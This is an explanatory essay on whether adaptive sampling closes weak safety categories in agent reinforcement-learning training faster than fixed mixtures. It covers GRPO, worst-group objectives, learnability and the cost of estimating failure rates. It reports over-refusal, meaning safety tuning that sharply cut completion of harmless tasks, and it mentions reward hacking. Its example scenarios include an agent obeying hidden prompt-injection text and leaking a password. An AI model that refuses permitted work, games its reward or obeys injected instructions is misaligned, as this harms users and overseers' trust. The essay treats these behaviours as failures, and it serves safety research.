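# Measuring whether adaptive sampling closes weak safety categories faster than fixed mixtures

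## Safety categories, fixed mixtures and adaptive sampling

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands, send messages or spend money. It works through a task in many steps with little supervision. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a judge scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In safety training, the tasks contain hazards. For example, a web page may hide an instruction to leak a password, or a vague request to tidy a folder may lead the agent to delete too much.

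Agents handle some hazards much worse than others, and limited training time has to be divided among them. A fixed mixture sets each hazard's share before training and keeps it constant. Adaptive sampling changes the shares during training, moving them towards hazards the agent has recently failed at. It is hard to establish whether this closes the gap in weak categories faster, and no published experiment appears to make the whole comparison for agent safety. The evidence comes from theory, reasoning tasks, and a few experiments on safety data that address only part of the question.

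### Scenarios, rollouts and categories

A scenario is one training or test situation, consisting of a task, an environment with tools, and a rule for judging whether the agent acted safely. Training scenarios come from a finite set called the pool. A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at one scenario. The failure rate of a scenario or group of scenarios is the share of rollouts that the judge marks unsafe.

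The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (2026), in *AgentDoG 1.5*, trained a small agent on such a pool. The pool held 15,222 tasks built around 323 tools, which ran in light Python simulations rather than on real computers. Programmed rules scored whether the agent finished the task, and a guard model, a language model trained to judge agents' behaviour, scored whether it stayed safe. The laboratory counts a rollout as unsafe if any step is unsafe. Reading a malicious instruction but ignoring it counts as safe.

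A category groups scenarios that share a type of risk. The laboratory's taxonomy sorts risks along three dimensions. The risk source is where danger enters, which can be the user's request, something the agent observes, a tool, or the agent's own reasoning. The failure mode is how the agent goes wrong, and the real-world harm is what follows. Suppose an agent summarises a web page, obeys hidden text on it, and prints a customer's password in its reply. The source is indirect prompt injection, the failure mode is unauthorized information disclosure, and the harm falls under privacy and confidentiality. The basic taxonomy has 8 sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms. An extension to coding agents and personal assistants brings these to 15, 21 and 11.

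A sampler needs each scenario's label before the rollout starts, so labels that can be known in advance are more useful. A scenario's designer knows where the danger will enter and roughly what harm could follow, but can only plan for a failure mode, since the agent may go wrong in some other way. *RUBAS* (2026), on reinforcement learning for agent safety, uses a different scheme that crosses 10 risk categories with 6 failure patterns, giving 60 cells.

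Failure rates differ between categories, which is the reason to shift shares among them. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) covers 16 risk subcategories and agents built on 12 models. Attack success rates were close to 60 percent for dangerous action execution, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and insufficient oversight. They were lower in subcategories with clearer boundaries, such as unauthorized decision-making.

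Fine categories leave small samples, however. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 trajectories, the step-by-step records of rollouts. It has 503 safe trajectories and 497 unsafe ones, and only the unsafe ones carry category labels. That leaves an average of 62 trajectories per risk source, 50 per harm and 36 per failure mode. Some categories fall well below the average. For example, the accuracies reported for the failure mode "choosing malicious tool" (5.6, 16.7 and 22.2 percent) are what 1, 3 and 4 correct answers out of 18 would give. The three dimensions allow 1,120 combinations, far too many to measure separately with 497 trajectories.

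ATBench tests guard models and does not measure how often agents fail, so these counts only show what a benchmark of that size can support. A test set of 1,000 labeled agent scenarios would have about twice as many per failure mode, 71 on average. The labels are also uncertain. Human annotators agreed on the failure mode in 67.3 percent of cases, and reviewers auditing the benchmark corrected fine-grained labels on about a quarter of the unsafe trajectories (129).

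### How GRPO learns from a group of rollouts

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this kind of training. The agent makes several rollouts on the same scenario, and the algorithm scores each one against the others. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R*<sub>G</sub>, rollout *g* receives the advantage

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

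A rollout's actions become more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If six rollouts in a group of eight are safe (reward 1) and two are unsafe (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each safe rollout then gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each unsafe one about −1.73. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the algorithm learns only from differences in reward within the group.

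If all eight rollouts are unsafe, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard practice and sets the advantage to zero in this case, so the rewards produce no gradient. The same happens when all eight are safe. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these scenarios "zero-variance prompts". The resulting set of rollouts is a zero-gradient group.

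Zero-gradient groups are common when the failure rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. If a scenario has failure rate *f* and the *G* rollouts in a group are independent, the chance of a zero-gradient group is *f*<sup>G</sup> + (1 − *f*)<sup>G</sup>. With eight rollouts, that chance is under 1 percent at a failure rate of 50 percent, 43 percent at 90 percent, and 66 percent at 95 percent. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) similarly finds that the signal is strongest when half the rollouts succeed. A sampler that favors the highest failure rates can therefore spend most of its rollouts on scenarios that don't yet provide a training signal.

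A graded reward can produce a gradient even when every rollout in a group is unsafe. For tasks with an injected attack, the reward in *AgentDoG 1.5* is 0.25·*U*·*S* + 0.25·*S* + 0.5·*U*, where *U* scores usefulness and *S* scores safety. If every rollout obeys the injected instruction and *S* is 0, the reward reduces to 0.5·*U*, so any gradient trains the model to finish the task but not to resist the attack.

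### Fixed mixtures

Three kinds of fixed mixture serve as baselines. For example, a pool might contain 1,000 scenarios in five categories, with 400 in the largest and 50 in the smallest. A mixture proportional to the pool gives these two categories 40 and 5 percent of the draws, so every scenario comes up equally often. A uniform mixture gives each category 20 percent, so each scenario in the smallest category comes up eight times as often as one in the largest. Fixed mixtures, like adaptive methods, can therefore repeat a few scenarios heavily.

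For a mixture tuned in advance, developers choose the shares by trying several sets in short pilot runs or by measuring failure rates at the start, then keep them fixed. This is the most demanding baseline. If adaptive sampling beats a uniform mixture but only matches a tuned one, the gain came from better shares, not from updating them during training.

Real safety training runs often fix some ratios by design. *AgentDoG 1.5* grouped its tasks into triplets of a harmless task, an attacked task and a malicious request, which kept the ratio between them constant. It used 8 rollouts per task, a batch size of 32 and at most 400 steps. If the batch size counts tasks, the longest run drew 12,800 tasks, fewer than the pool contains. An agent trained that way has little chance to memorize individual scenarios, but an adaptive sampler that returned to failed scenarios would give it more.

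### Adaptive sampling by category and by scenario

The simplest adaptive rule makes each category's share proportional to its recent failure rate, with a minimum share so that no category disappears. The table applies this rule to five categories, using invented figures. Each category receives 10 percent of the draws, and the rule divides the remaining 50 percent in proportion to the failure rates.

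| Category | Recent failure rate | Share with no minimum | Share with a 10% minimum | Scenarios in a batch of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 80% | 50% | 35% | 28 |
| Destructive commands | 40% | 25% | 22.5% | 18 |
| Unapproved payments | 20% | 12.5% | 16.25% | 13 |
| Misdirected messages | 16% | 10% | 15% | 12 |
| Skipped approvals | 4% | 2.5% | 11.25% | 9 |

A uniform mixture would draw 16 scenarios from every category. Suppose that after some training the failure rate for data leakage halves to 40 percent while the other rates stay the same. Under adaptive sampling, the share of scenarios for data leakage drops from 35 to about 27 percent, and the share for destructive commands rises from 22.5 to about 27 percent, although the agent has become no worse at them. Besides giving the agent practice, the minimum for each category provides the rollouts needed to notice if the agent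 is forgetting its strong categories.

A category's assigned share of the draws differs from its realized share, which is the fraction of the useful training signal it supplies. If every scenario in a category has the same failure rate and the agent makes eight rollouts on each, between two and three of the nine groups on skipped approvals will contain both safe and unsafe rollouts. The whole batch yields about 63 such mixed groups. Measured by mixed groups, skipped approvals supply about 4 percent of the signal, although they receive 11.25 percent of the draws.

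A category can also have a high average failure rate but produce no gradient. A failure rate of 80 percent for data leakage could mean that the agent always fails on four in five scenarios and never fails on the rest. All 28 groups would then be zero-gradient groups, and the rule would still assign more than a third of the batch to data leakage.

Sampling by individual scenario deals with this by keeping a record for each scenario and favouring those with mixed results or those the agent recently failed. However, each scenario's estimate then comes from only a handful of rollouts, so it is noisy. This method also draws some scenarios repeatedly, and the agent is most likely to memorize those.

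### The sampler in UI-Mate

*UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes an adaptive sampler used in a real run of an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The sampler's categories are application domains, and it tracks success at ordinary computer tasks, not safety. The same method would work with failure rates on safety scenarios.

Each training iteration uses a fixed number of tasks, and each task produces one group of rollouts. The team splits these tasks into two parts. The base part follows the distribution of domains in the pool, as a proportional mixture would, and the adaptive part goes to weak domains. No task appears twice in a batch.

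The sampler identifies weak domains from a window of recent rollouts. For each domain *d*, it calculates the success rate *p*<sub>d</sub> by dividing the number of successful trajectories by the number of valid ones. It calculates the overall rate *p̄* the same way, pooling the trajectories of all eligible domains. A domain counts as weak when *p̄* − *p*<sub>d</sub> ≥ *δ*, where *δ* is a positive gap that the team sets beforehand. The description omits the value of *δ*, the window length and the budget split, so the rule is hard to reproduce exactly.

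A crashed virtual machine can look like a failed attempt, so the team discards rollouts corrupted by environment errors. It also leaves out any domain with too few valid trajectories or too many such errors. In safety training, a crash could instead look like a success, because an agent whose tools have crashed can do little harm. The adaptive part starts only when at least two domains have reliable estimates and at least one is weak. A cap limits how many tasks any one domain can supply. Between tasks of similar priority, the sampler favors those whose recent groups held both successes and failures, so the category-based rule also samples partly by scenario. Any unused adaptive budget returns to the base part.

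If the window counts adaptive draws along with base draws, sampling a weak domain more often can make it look less weak even without any learning, because the extra draws lower the pooled average. Suppose three domains show 240 successes in 400 valid trajectories, 150 in 200, and 30 in 100. The overall success rate is 60 percent, and the third domain trails it by 30 points. If the sampler draws the third domain three times as often and its success rate doesn't change, that domain shows 90 successes in 300. The overall rate falls to 53 percent, and the gap narrows to 23 points.

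The team does not compare this sampler with base sampling alone. It tests the sampler only in combination with a process credit model, which shifts the learning signal towards the decisive steps of a rollout, against standard training on outcomes. Models trained with both often reached comparable performance in fewer than half as many updates, with no consistent gain in final success. How much the sampler contributed to this speedup is unknown. Counting updates also favours the combined method, because the team drops zero-gradient groups before updating, so the saving in rollouts may be smaller.

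A safety version would also have to rely on an imperfect judge. Even in *UI-Mate*, where programs check the final state of the computer, an audit found that roughly 18 percent of the checks that had passed an earlier filter did not match their instructions. Guard models are even less exact. The 4-billion-parameter guard in *AgentDoG 1.5* classified 72.4 percent of ATBench trajectories correctly. If a judge's false alarms cluster in one category, that category will keep looking weak and the sampler will keep drawing examples from it.

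### What counts as closing a category

Closing a category means bringing its failure rate on fresh scenarios below a threshold set in advance, and keeping it there. Fresh scenarios are those never drawn in training or used by the sampler to set shares. With a threshold of 5 percent, an agent whose failure rate reaches 4 percent at step 120, rises to 9 percent at step 160 and stays at 4 percent from step 200 has closed the category at step 200. Time to threshold can be measured in training steps, rollouts or hours. A method that uses many rollouts to measure failure rates can reach the threshold in fewer training steps than another method but need more rollouts in total.

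A low failure rate means little if the agent achieved it through over-refusal, which is declining or abandoning harmless tasks. Over-refusal can close every category at once. The laboratory's supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example trajectories, lowered attack success on AgentDyn, a test of resistance to injected instructions, from 12.08 to 0.97 percent. It also lowered completion of harmless tasks from 49.44 to 6.11 percent. Ordinary tool-use examples alone had cut completion to 25 percent, so the safety data accounts for only part of the loss. Any claim that a category has closed should be accompanied by the completion rate for harmless tasks.

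The curve for a weak category may fall faster under adaptive sampling, with no rise in refusals, for several reasons. The agent may have generalized, so that extra practice on data leakage helps it in leakage scenarios it has never met. It may instead have memorized pool items, for example by learning that one particular file name signals a trap, which tests on held-out scenarios can expose. The fall can also be a measurement artefact. Suppose a sampler selects scenarios on which the agent failed all four rollouts. A scenario with a true failure rate of 50 percent produces that result one time in sixteen. When the sampler draws those scenarios again, the agent fails on half the rollouts on average, so the curve drops from 100 percent to 50 without any learning.

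## What theory predicts about shifting training towards weak categories

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the average reward over the pool. An agent can do well on that average and still leak data most of the time, as long as it improves enough in other categories. Adaptive sampling aims instead to make the agent's worst category as good as possible.

### The worst-category objective

Let *f*<sub>k</sub>(*θ*) be the failure rate in category *k*, where *θ* stands for the agent's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If safe rollouts earn a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0, maximizing the worst category's reward means minimizing the highest failure rate:

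$$\min_\theta \max_k f_k(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k f_k(\theta)$$

Here *q* is a set of category shares that add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average never exceeds its largest member, and equals it when that member has all the weight. The right-hand side describes a game in which training changes *θ* to lower the failure rate and an opponent changes the shares to raise it. Researchers call this group distributionally robust optimization (GDRO).

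The opponent's best reply is always to put all training on the category that is currently worst. Suppose the failure rate is 41 percent for data leakage and 40 percent for destructive commands. All training goes to data leakage. A few updates later, its failure rate is 38 percent, so all training moves to destructive commands. Without training, the leakage rate may rise until it is the worst again, and training then moves back. Categories that are never the worst get no training. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) derived this behaviour for GRPO in *Multi-Task GRPO* and also observed it in a real run.

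A softer opponent avoids the problem. Prompt-GDRO, a method that Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, introduced for mathematical reasoning, rests on an objective that rewards the opponent for spreading its shares:

$$\max_q \; \sum_k q_k f_k + \frac{1}{\eta} H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

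The entropy *H* is highest when all shares are equal and zero when one category has everything. A larger *η* makes it count for less. At the maximum, *f*<sub>k</sub> − (log *q*<sub>k</sub> + 1)/*η* must equal the same constant for every category, since otherwise moving a little weight from one category to another would help. Solving for *q*<sub>k</sub> and making the shares add up to 1 gives

$$q_k = \frac{e^{\eta f_k}}{\sum_j e^{\eta f_j}}$$

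Substituting these shares into the objective gives (1/*η*) log Σ *e*<sup>*η f*<sub>k</sub></sup>, the log-sum-exp or "soft worst-group" objective. It lies between the worst failure rate and that rate plus (log *K*)/*η*. The soft objective's gradient is the average of the categories' gradients, weighted by *q*<sub>k</sub>. Drawing scenarios in these shares and descending the gradient of the failure rate therefore lowers the soft objective.

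The table applies the formula to the five invented categories used earlier.

| Category | Failure rate | Share at *η* = 1 | Share at *η* = 5 | Share at *η* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 80% | 31% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Destructive commands | 40% | 21% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| Unapproved payments | 20% | 17% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Misdirected messages | 16% | 16% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Skipped approvals | 4% | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% |

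In the textbook version of the update, each new share is proportional to the old share times *e*<sup>*η f*<sub>k</sub></sup>, so the effect compounds. With *η* = 0.5 and a gap of 40 points between two categories, one update multiplies the ratio of their shares by 1.22, and twenty updates multiply it by 55. Even a small *η* ends up close to the strict rule if the ranking stays the same for long. Prompt-GDRO avoids this by exponentiating a moving average, in which old measurements lose half their influence after five or six updates.

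Panaganti and colleagues also prove that the worst-category loss of the averaged parameters approaches the best achievable value if every category's loss is a convex function of the parameters and the loss estimates are unbiased. When the losses are failure rates and *η* is well chosen, the opponent contributes at most √(log *K* / 2*T*) to the remaining gap after *T* updates. With 400 updates, that is 4.5 percentage points for 5 categories and 7.2 points for 60, so in theory this bound grows slowly with the number of categories. However, neural network losses are not convex, and Panaganti and colleagues present the theorem as an idealized picture of training, with no guarantee for GRPO.

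### Prompt-GDRO in practice

Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 14,100 mathematics problems. At each run's best checkpoint, they measured pass@8, the share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. Compared with plain GRPO, Prompt-GDRO raised pass@8 from 50.74 to 55.68 percent at 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.31 to 63.70 percent at 4 billion, and from 62.04 to 67.60 percent at 8 billion. These are relative gains of 9.74, 13.13 and 8.96 percent.

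A smaller study on the MATH benchmark is more relevant to weak categories because it reports the success rate in the worst group. That rate was 33.92 percent with GRPO, 37.7 percent with a simpler form of GDRO, and 39.6 percent with Prompt-GDRO. The simpler form concentrated training on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread it across about 24.

These results are only indirect evidence for adaptive sampling by safety category. The main experiments sort problems into ten difficulty bins, and a problem changes bin as the model's success on it changes. Prompts in a risk category stay there, so the category's failure rate can fall only through learning. Prompt-GDRO also draws hard problems no more often than GRPO does. It multiplies their advantages by a weight capped at 15. This avoids repeating the same problems, but the weight has no effect when a problem's sampled responses all succeed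 or all fail, because the gradient is then zero. Extra draws would at least give the model more chances to produce a mix of successes and failures.

Another problem is that Prompt-GDRO bases its weights on the GRPO loss. Ramesh and colleagues point out that this loss takes similar values when all rollouts fail and when all succeed, so they base their own weights on rewards instead. Early in Prompt-GDRO's runs, the weights leaned towards bins with higher success rates than the typical problem had. Panaganti and colleagues read this as a focus on problems at the edge of the model's ability. But equal weights on all ten bins would produce the same lean as long as most problems are in the lowest bin, so the pattern is only weak evidence that the method identified problems at that edge.

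### A toy model of speed-up and transfer

None of this gives the size of the speed-up to expect in a weak category. A toy model helps here. Suppose the failure rate falls exponentially with the number *n* of rollout groups spent on the category:

$$f(n) = f_0\, e^{-n/T}$$

If the category starts at 50 percent, *T* is 1,000 groups, and the threshold is 5 percent, closing the category takes about 2,303 of its own groups (1,000 × ln 10). If the category gets 20 percent of all groups, training takes about 11,500 groups in total. At a 50 percent share it takes about 4,600, which is 2.5 times faster.

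This assumes that training on other categories doesn't improve the weak one. If a group from another category helps as much as *w* groups from the weak category, giving the weak category a share *s* of the groups produces an effective rate of *s* + *w*(1 − *s*), and the totals change considerably.

| Value of a group from another category | Total groups at a 20% share | Total groups at a 50% share | Speed-up |
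|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (interference) | 19,190 | 5,120 | 3.75 |
| 0 (no transfer) | 11,510 | 4,610 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3,840 | 3,070 | 1.25 |
| 1 (full transfer) | 2,300 | 2,300 | 1 |

The more the agent generalizes across categories, the less adaptive sampling can speed up learning in a weak category. A small measured speed-up may therefore mean that the agent was already learning the weak category well from the fixed mixture.

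Shifting training towards the weak category delays the others. Suppose there are four others, each starting at 10 percent with the same *T* and no transfer, so that each needs 693 groups. A uniform mixture closes these four after about 3,470 groups in total and the weak category after 11,510. Giving the weak category half of all groups closes it after 4,610 but delays the other four to 5,550.

The five categories together need 5,075 groups, and no schedule can close them all in fewer. A fixed mixture can match that minimum by giving 45.4 percent of groups to the weak category and 13.7 percent to each of the others. In this model, adaptive sampling can close all five categories with less than half the groups a uniform mixture needs. It can only match the best fixed mixture, but it doesn't require knowing the right shares beforehand.

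### Failure rate and learnability

The exponential curve assumes that each group of attempts reduces the failure rate by the same proportion, whether that rate is 99 percent or 50 percent. This is too optimistic for group-relative algorithms, because they learn from groups that contain both successes and failures, and an agent that nearly always fails rarely produces them. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) instead rank training situations by learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. Here *p* is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and 1 − *p* is the room left for improvement. Their product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half and falls to zero when *p* is 0 or 1.

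Replacing the exponential curve with one whose slope is proportional to *f*(1 − *f*) changes the toy model's results substantially. With *T* still at 1,000, a category that starts at 50 percent needs about 2,940 groups to reach 5 percent. One that starts at 99 percent needs 7,540, including 4,600 just to reach 50 percent.

Several analyses support the general shape. *MMR1* (2025) proves, under standard smoothness conditions, that the expected improvement from one update is at least proportional to the variance of the rewards on that prompt. Under GRPO, the improvement falls off more gently because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives an expression for the gradient, and one more line of algebra gives a factor of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), multiplied by how differently successful and failed rollouts push the parameters. This factor is 60 percent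 of its maximum at a failure rate of 90 percent, and a fifth of its maximum at 99 percent.

That calculation assumes very large groups. Small groups lose more signal at these failure rates because many of them are zero-gradient groups, so some training systems keep generating rollouts until they have both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the expected number of rollouts at about 10 when the success rate is 10 percent, and the same formula gives 100 when it is 1 percent.

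Learnability ranks the categories differently from failure rate. Among the five invented categories, shares proportional to *f*(1 − *f*) would be 33 percent for destructive commands, 22 percent each for data leakage and unapproved payments, 18 percent for misdirected messages and 5 percent for skipped approvals. The worst category no longer comes first, and a failure rate of 80 percent gets the same weight as one of 20 percent. This sampler makes fast progress overall but doesn't optimize the worst-category objective. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models on reasoning questions and reports higher final test accuracy, reached in as little as a third of the training steps.

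Some failures will persist however much the agent trains. For example, a simulated file tool may delete a folder whatever command it receives. The judge's false alarms also limit how low the measured failure rate can go. If the judge wrongly flags 6 percent of safe rollouts in one category, that category can never reach a 5 percent threshold.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the general point to robots. A sampler gets the least noisy estimate of the average gradient by drawing each scenario in proportion to its frequency times the size of its gradient, then weighting the results to undo the oversampling. The scenarios with the highest failure risk may not have the largest gradients, because some failures are unavoidable. When a robot learns by imitating expert demonstrations, even a success that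 was nearly a failure can have a large gradient. The paper still uses predicted risk as a practical stand-in for gradient size.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, note that sampling by learnability can keep selecting a situation whose outcome is random, because its success rate can stay near 50 percent forever. In safety training, a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on borderline behaviour would have this effect. The paper suggests adding a measure of learning progress, the rate at which success is changing. *PAC* (2026) does something similar in multi-task reasoning, combining the size of GRPO's updates with measured gains in reward. It reached the baselines' average scores in fewer rollout steps, but its experiments do not cover safety.

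Methods differ on how to weight a category that has stalled. Ramesh and colleagues give more weight to tasks that are both weak and failing to improve, which keeps neglected tasks from stagnating. PAC's rule, by contrast, lowers a task's priority when it is not improving. Adding weight is the right response if the category has stalled from too little training, but not if its scenarios are broken. Failure rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to inspect a sample of the failures.

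### *No Regrets* and the comparison with random sampling

These problems had already come up in research on environment design, where methods generate or select levels, such as mazes or obstacle courses, to train an agent on. Many of these methods look for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. Computing regret requires the best possible policy for each level, so in practice the methods approximate it.

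Rutherford and colleagues tested two common scores on 2,500 levels of JaxNav, a simulated robot navigation task, spread evenly across success rates. One score, maximum Monte Carlo, did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. The other, positive value loss, correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also favoured levels the agent had already solved. The methods therefore did much of their training on levels from which the agent could learn little more. In the version of JaxNav with several robots, leading methods that used these scores failed to beat random sampling of levels.

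Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), and mixes them with new random levels during training. It beat the existing methods on worst-case tests in single-robot JaxNav and two grid-world environments, and on average success in multi-robot JaxNav. Measuring success rates takes extra rollouts, so where these added much computing time, Rutherford and colleagues gave their method fewer training updates.

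Their worst-case test suits the question of weak categories well because it can reveal differences that don't show up in averages. They generate 10,000 solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and select the few percent where it does worst. They then rerun the agent on those levels and report only the new results, which removes the selection artefact described earlier. In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar average success over the full set, and learnability sampling did better only on the worst levels.

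Rutherford and colleagues also ranked levels by failure rate, 1 − *p*. This did about as well as ranking by learnability when unsolvable levels were excluded. When they were included, as they would be in realistic use, it did poorly because it kept choosing levels that no agent could solve.

Later work has qualified the case for learnability. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to a standard maze task. Only a small fraction of random mazes required the key, and learnability sampling did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome of an attempt carries too little information when a rare feature makes some levels much harder. They propose a score based on how far the agent falls short of its own predictions during the attempt, which did better. Any level the agent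 has never solved scores zero, which excludes impossible levels but also solvable ones the agent hasn't solved yet.

Mitsides and colleagues compared methods in Craftax, a survival game with a long chain of skills. Ordinary training on fresh random worlds was the strongest baseline, with a mean return of 41.59, ahead of learnability sampling and an older method that replays high-scoring levels. Those two methods could choose only among random seeds, which change the terrain but not the skills needed, so choosing between seeds could help only a little. Learnability sampling also made fewer updates within the same number of game steps. In the team's own system, where a language model writes new levels by modifying old ones, choosing the starting level by learnability gave a return of 48.55, compared with 46.44 for choosing it at random.

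### When to expect a gain, no gain or harm

Theory predicts the largest gain when categories have little in common and nobody knows in advance which are hard. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, study a learner that must find one predictor with error below *ε* on each of *k* data sources. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a fixed allocation needs *dk*/*ε* samples and an adaptive one needs (*d* + *k*)/*ε*, where *d* measures the complexity of the set of candidate predictors. For *d* = 1,000, *k* = 10 and *ε* = 0.05, the fixed allocation needs 200,000 samples and the adaptive one about 20,000. Adaptive sampling limited to four rounds needs about 63,000, so a sampler may not need to update its category shares at every step.

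These results assume that a perfect predictor exists and that every sample has a correct label. A correctly labeled sample is far more informative than a zero-gradient group. The hard cases in the proof combine unrelated sources with unknown difficulties. A learner that knew the difficulties could set good shares at the start and keep them, as in the toy model.

Adaptive sampling should gain little over a fixed mixture if training transfers strongly between categories or if the fixed mixture is already well tuned. It should also gain little if it selects training data by a feature that has little to do with what the agent can learn next. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-to-hard training orders with uniform sampling on deductive reasoning and found no consistent benefit for any model or training method. Those orders were based on the structure of the problems, not on the model's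 failures, so the result is stronger evidence against ordering by difficulty than against adaptive sampling.

A category in which the agent almost never succeeds may also gain nothing from a larger share, but easier scenarios can help. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) shows that training in stages saves samples if and only if the stages together are no harder, up to constants, than the final task attempted directly. For example, if a safe outcome requires two steps and the agent gets each right 10 percent of the time, it needs about 100 tries to get both right in one attempt, but only about 20 in total to get each right separately.

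Shifting training towards weak categories does harm when it leaves the agent too little ordinary practice. He et al. demonstrate this with a small neural network that learned to classify points under one general rule with ten regions of exceptions. They compared two training sets, each with 110 examples, 10 of them from exception regions. The first set covered one exception region and ten ordinary regions, while the second covered ten exception regions and one ordinary region. The second set raised accuracy from 45.4 to 77.2 percent on the nine exception regions missing from the first, but lowered it from 92.4 to 70.8 percent on ordinary points. An agent that followed the same pattern would become safer in its weak categories but worse at routine work. However, the task is artificial, and the second set covered a far narrower range of ordinary cases than a sampler with a sensible minimum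 share would.

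## The rollout cost of estimating failure rates during training

The calculations so far treated each category's failure rate as known. A real sampler has to estimate it from rollouts, and agent rollouts are slow and expensive.

### Sample size for one category

When *n* independent rollouts estimate a failure rate *f*, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

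A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. At a failure rate of 20 percent, 50 rollouts give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and 400 rollouts give about 4.

With many categories, noise alone can make one look weak. Suppose 20 categories all have a true failure rate of 20 percent and each gets 50 rollouts. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 31 percent. The sampler will shift training towards that category, and its next estimate will probably be lower because of regression to the mean, the selection artefact described earlier.

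Telling two categories apart takes more data. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> at the usual 5 percent significance level, each category needs about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{f_1(1-f_1) + f_2(1-f_2)}{(f_1-f_2)^2}$$

independent rollouts. For rates of 20 and 10 percent, that is 196 per category.

### Repeated rollouts on the same scenario

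The eight rollouts in a GRPO group share a scenario, so they are not independent evidence about the category. If *ρ* is the correlation between rollouts on the same scenario and *G* is the group size, grouping multiplies the variance of the estimate by the design effect, 1 + (*G* − 1)*ρ*. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that half the variation in outcomes comes from differences between scenarios. The design effect would then be 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, and each category would need about 880 rollouts, or 110 groups, instead of 196 rollouts. Twenty categories would need about 17,600 rollouts.

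*AgentDoG 1.5* used 102,400 rollouts in its longest run, if its batch size counts tasks. One round of failure-rate estimates for 20 categories would add 17 percent to that.

Probes, which are rollouts made only for measurement, can avoid the design effect by running each scenario once. That takes 196 different scenarios per category, and a small category may have only 50. If the sampler only needs the average over those 50, probing all of them means that differences between scenarios add no error. With the same correlation of 0.5, about 100 rollouts, two per scenario, are then enough. The resulting estimate is accurate for those 50 scenarios but is much weaker evidence about new ones.

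When a category shows no failures, the standard error formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If *n* independent rollouts are all safe, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Sixty safe rollouts therefore put the limit at about 5 percent, and 300 put it at about 1 percent. With a design effect of 4.5, a 5 percent limit takes about 270 safe rollouts.

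### Delay in a moving window

The agent changes as it trains, so old rollouts measure an earlier version of it. A moving window keeps only rollouts from the last *W* steps. A longer window contains more rollouts, so its average is less noisy, but that average reflects the agent as it was about *W*/2 steps ago.

Suppose 20 categories share 256 rollouts per step equally, so each gets about 13. One category's failure rate is near 20 percent and falling by 0.2 percentage points per step. The errors below assume the same design effect of 4.5.

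| Window | Rollouts in the window | Standard error | Error from delay | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 128 | 7.5 points | 1 point | 7.6 points |
| 30 steps | 384 | 4.3 points | 3 points | 5.3 points |
| 100 steps | 1,280 | 2.4 points | 10 points | 10.3 points |

A window of about 30 steps is best here, and its typical error is still 5 points. If the failure rate fell twice as fast, the best window would shrink to about 19 steps and the error would grow. Adaptive sampling makes failure rates harder to estimate for strong categories. A category whose share drops to a quarter needs a window four times as long for the same standard error, so the sampler is slow to detect a rise in that category's failure rate.

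### Bias from the sampler and the judge

More rollouts reduce noise but not bias. One source of bias is the oversampling of hard scenarios. Suppose the agent fails 60 percent of the time on half of a category's scenarios and 10 percent of the time on the rest, for a true average of 35 percent. If the sampler draws the hard half three times as often, the raw failure rate in training is 47.5 percent. The category looks weaker than it is, so the sampler gives it even more training. Later the bias can reverse, because the agent may memorize the scenarios it sees most while the others stay just as hard.

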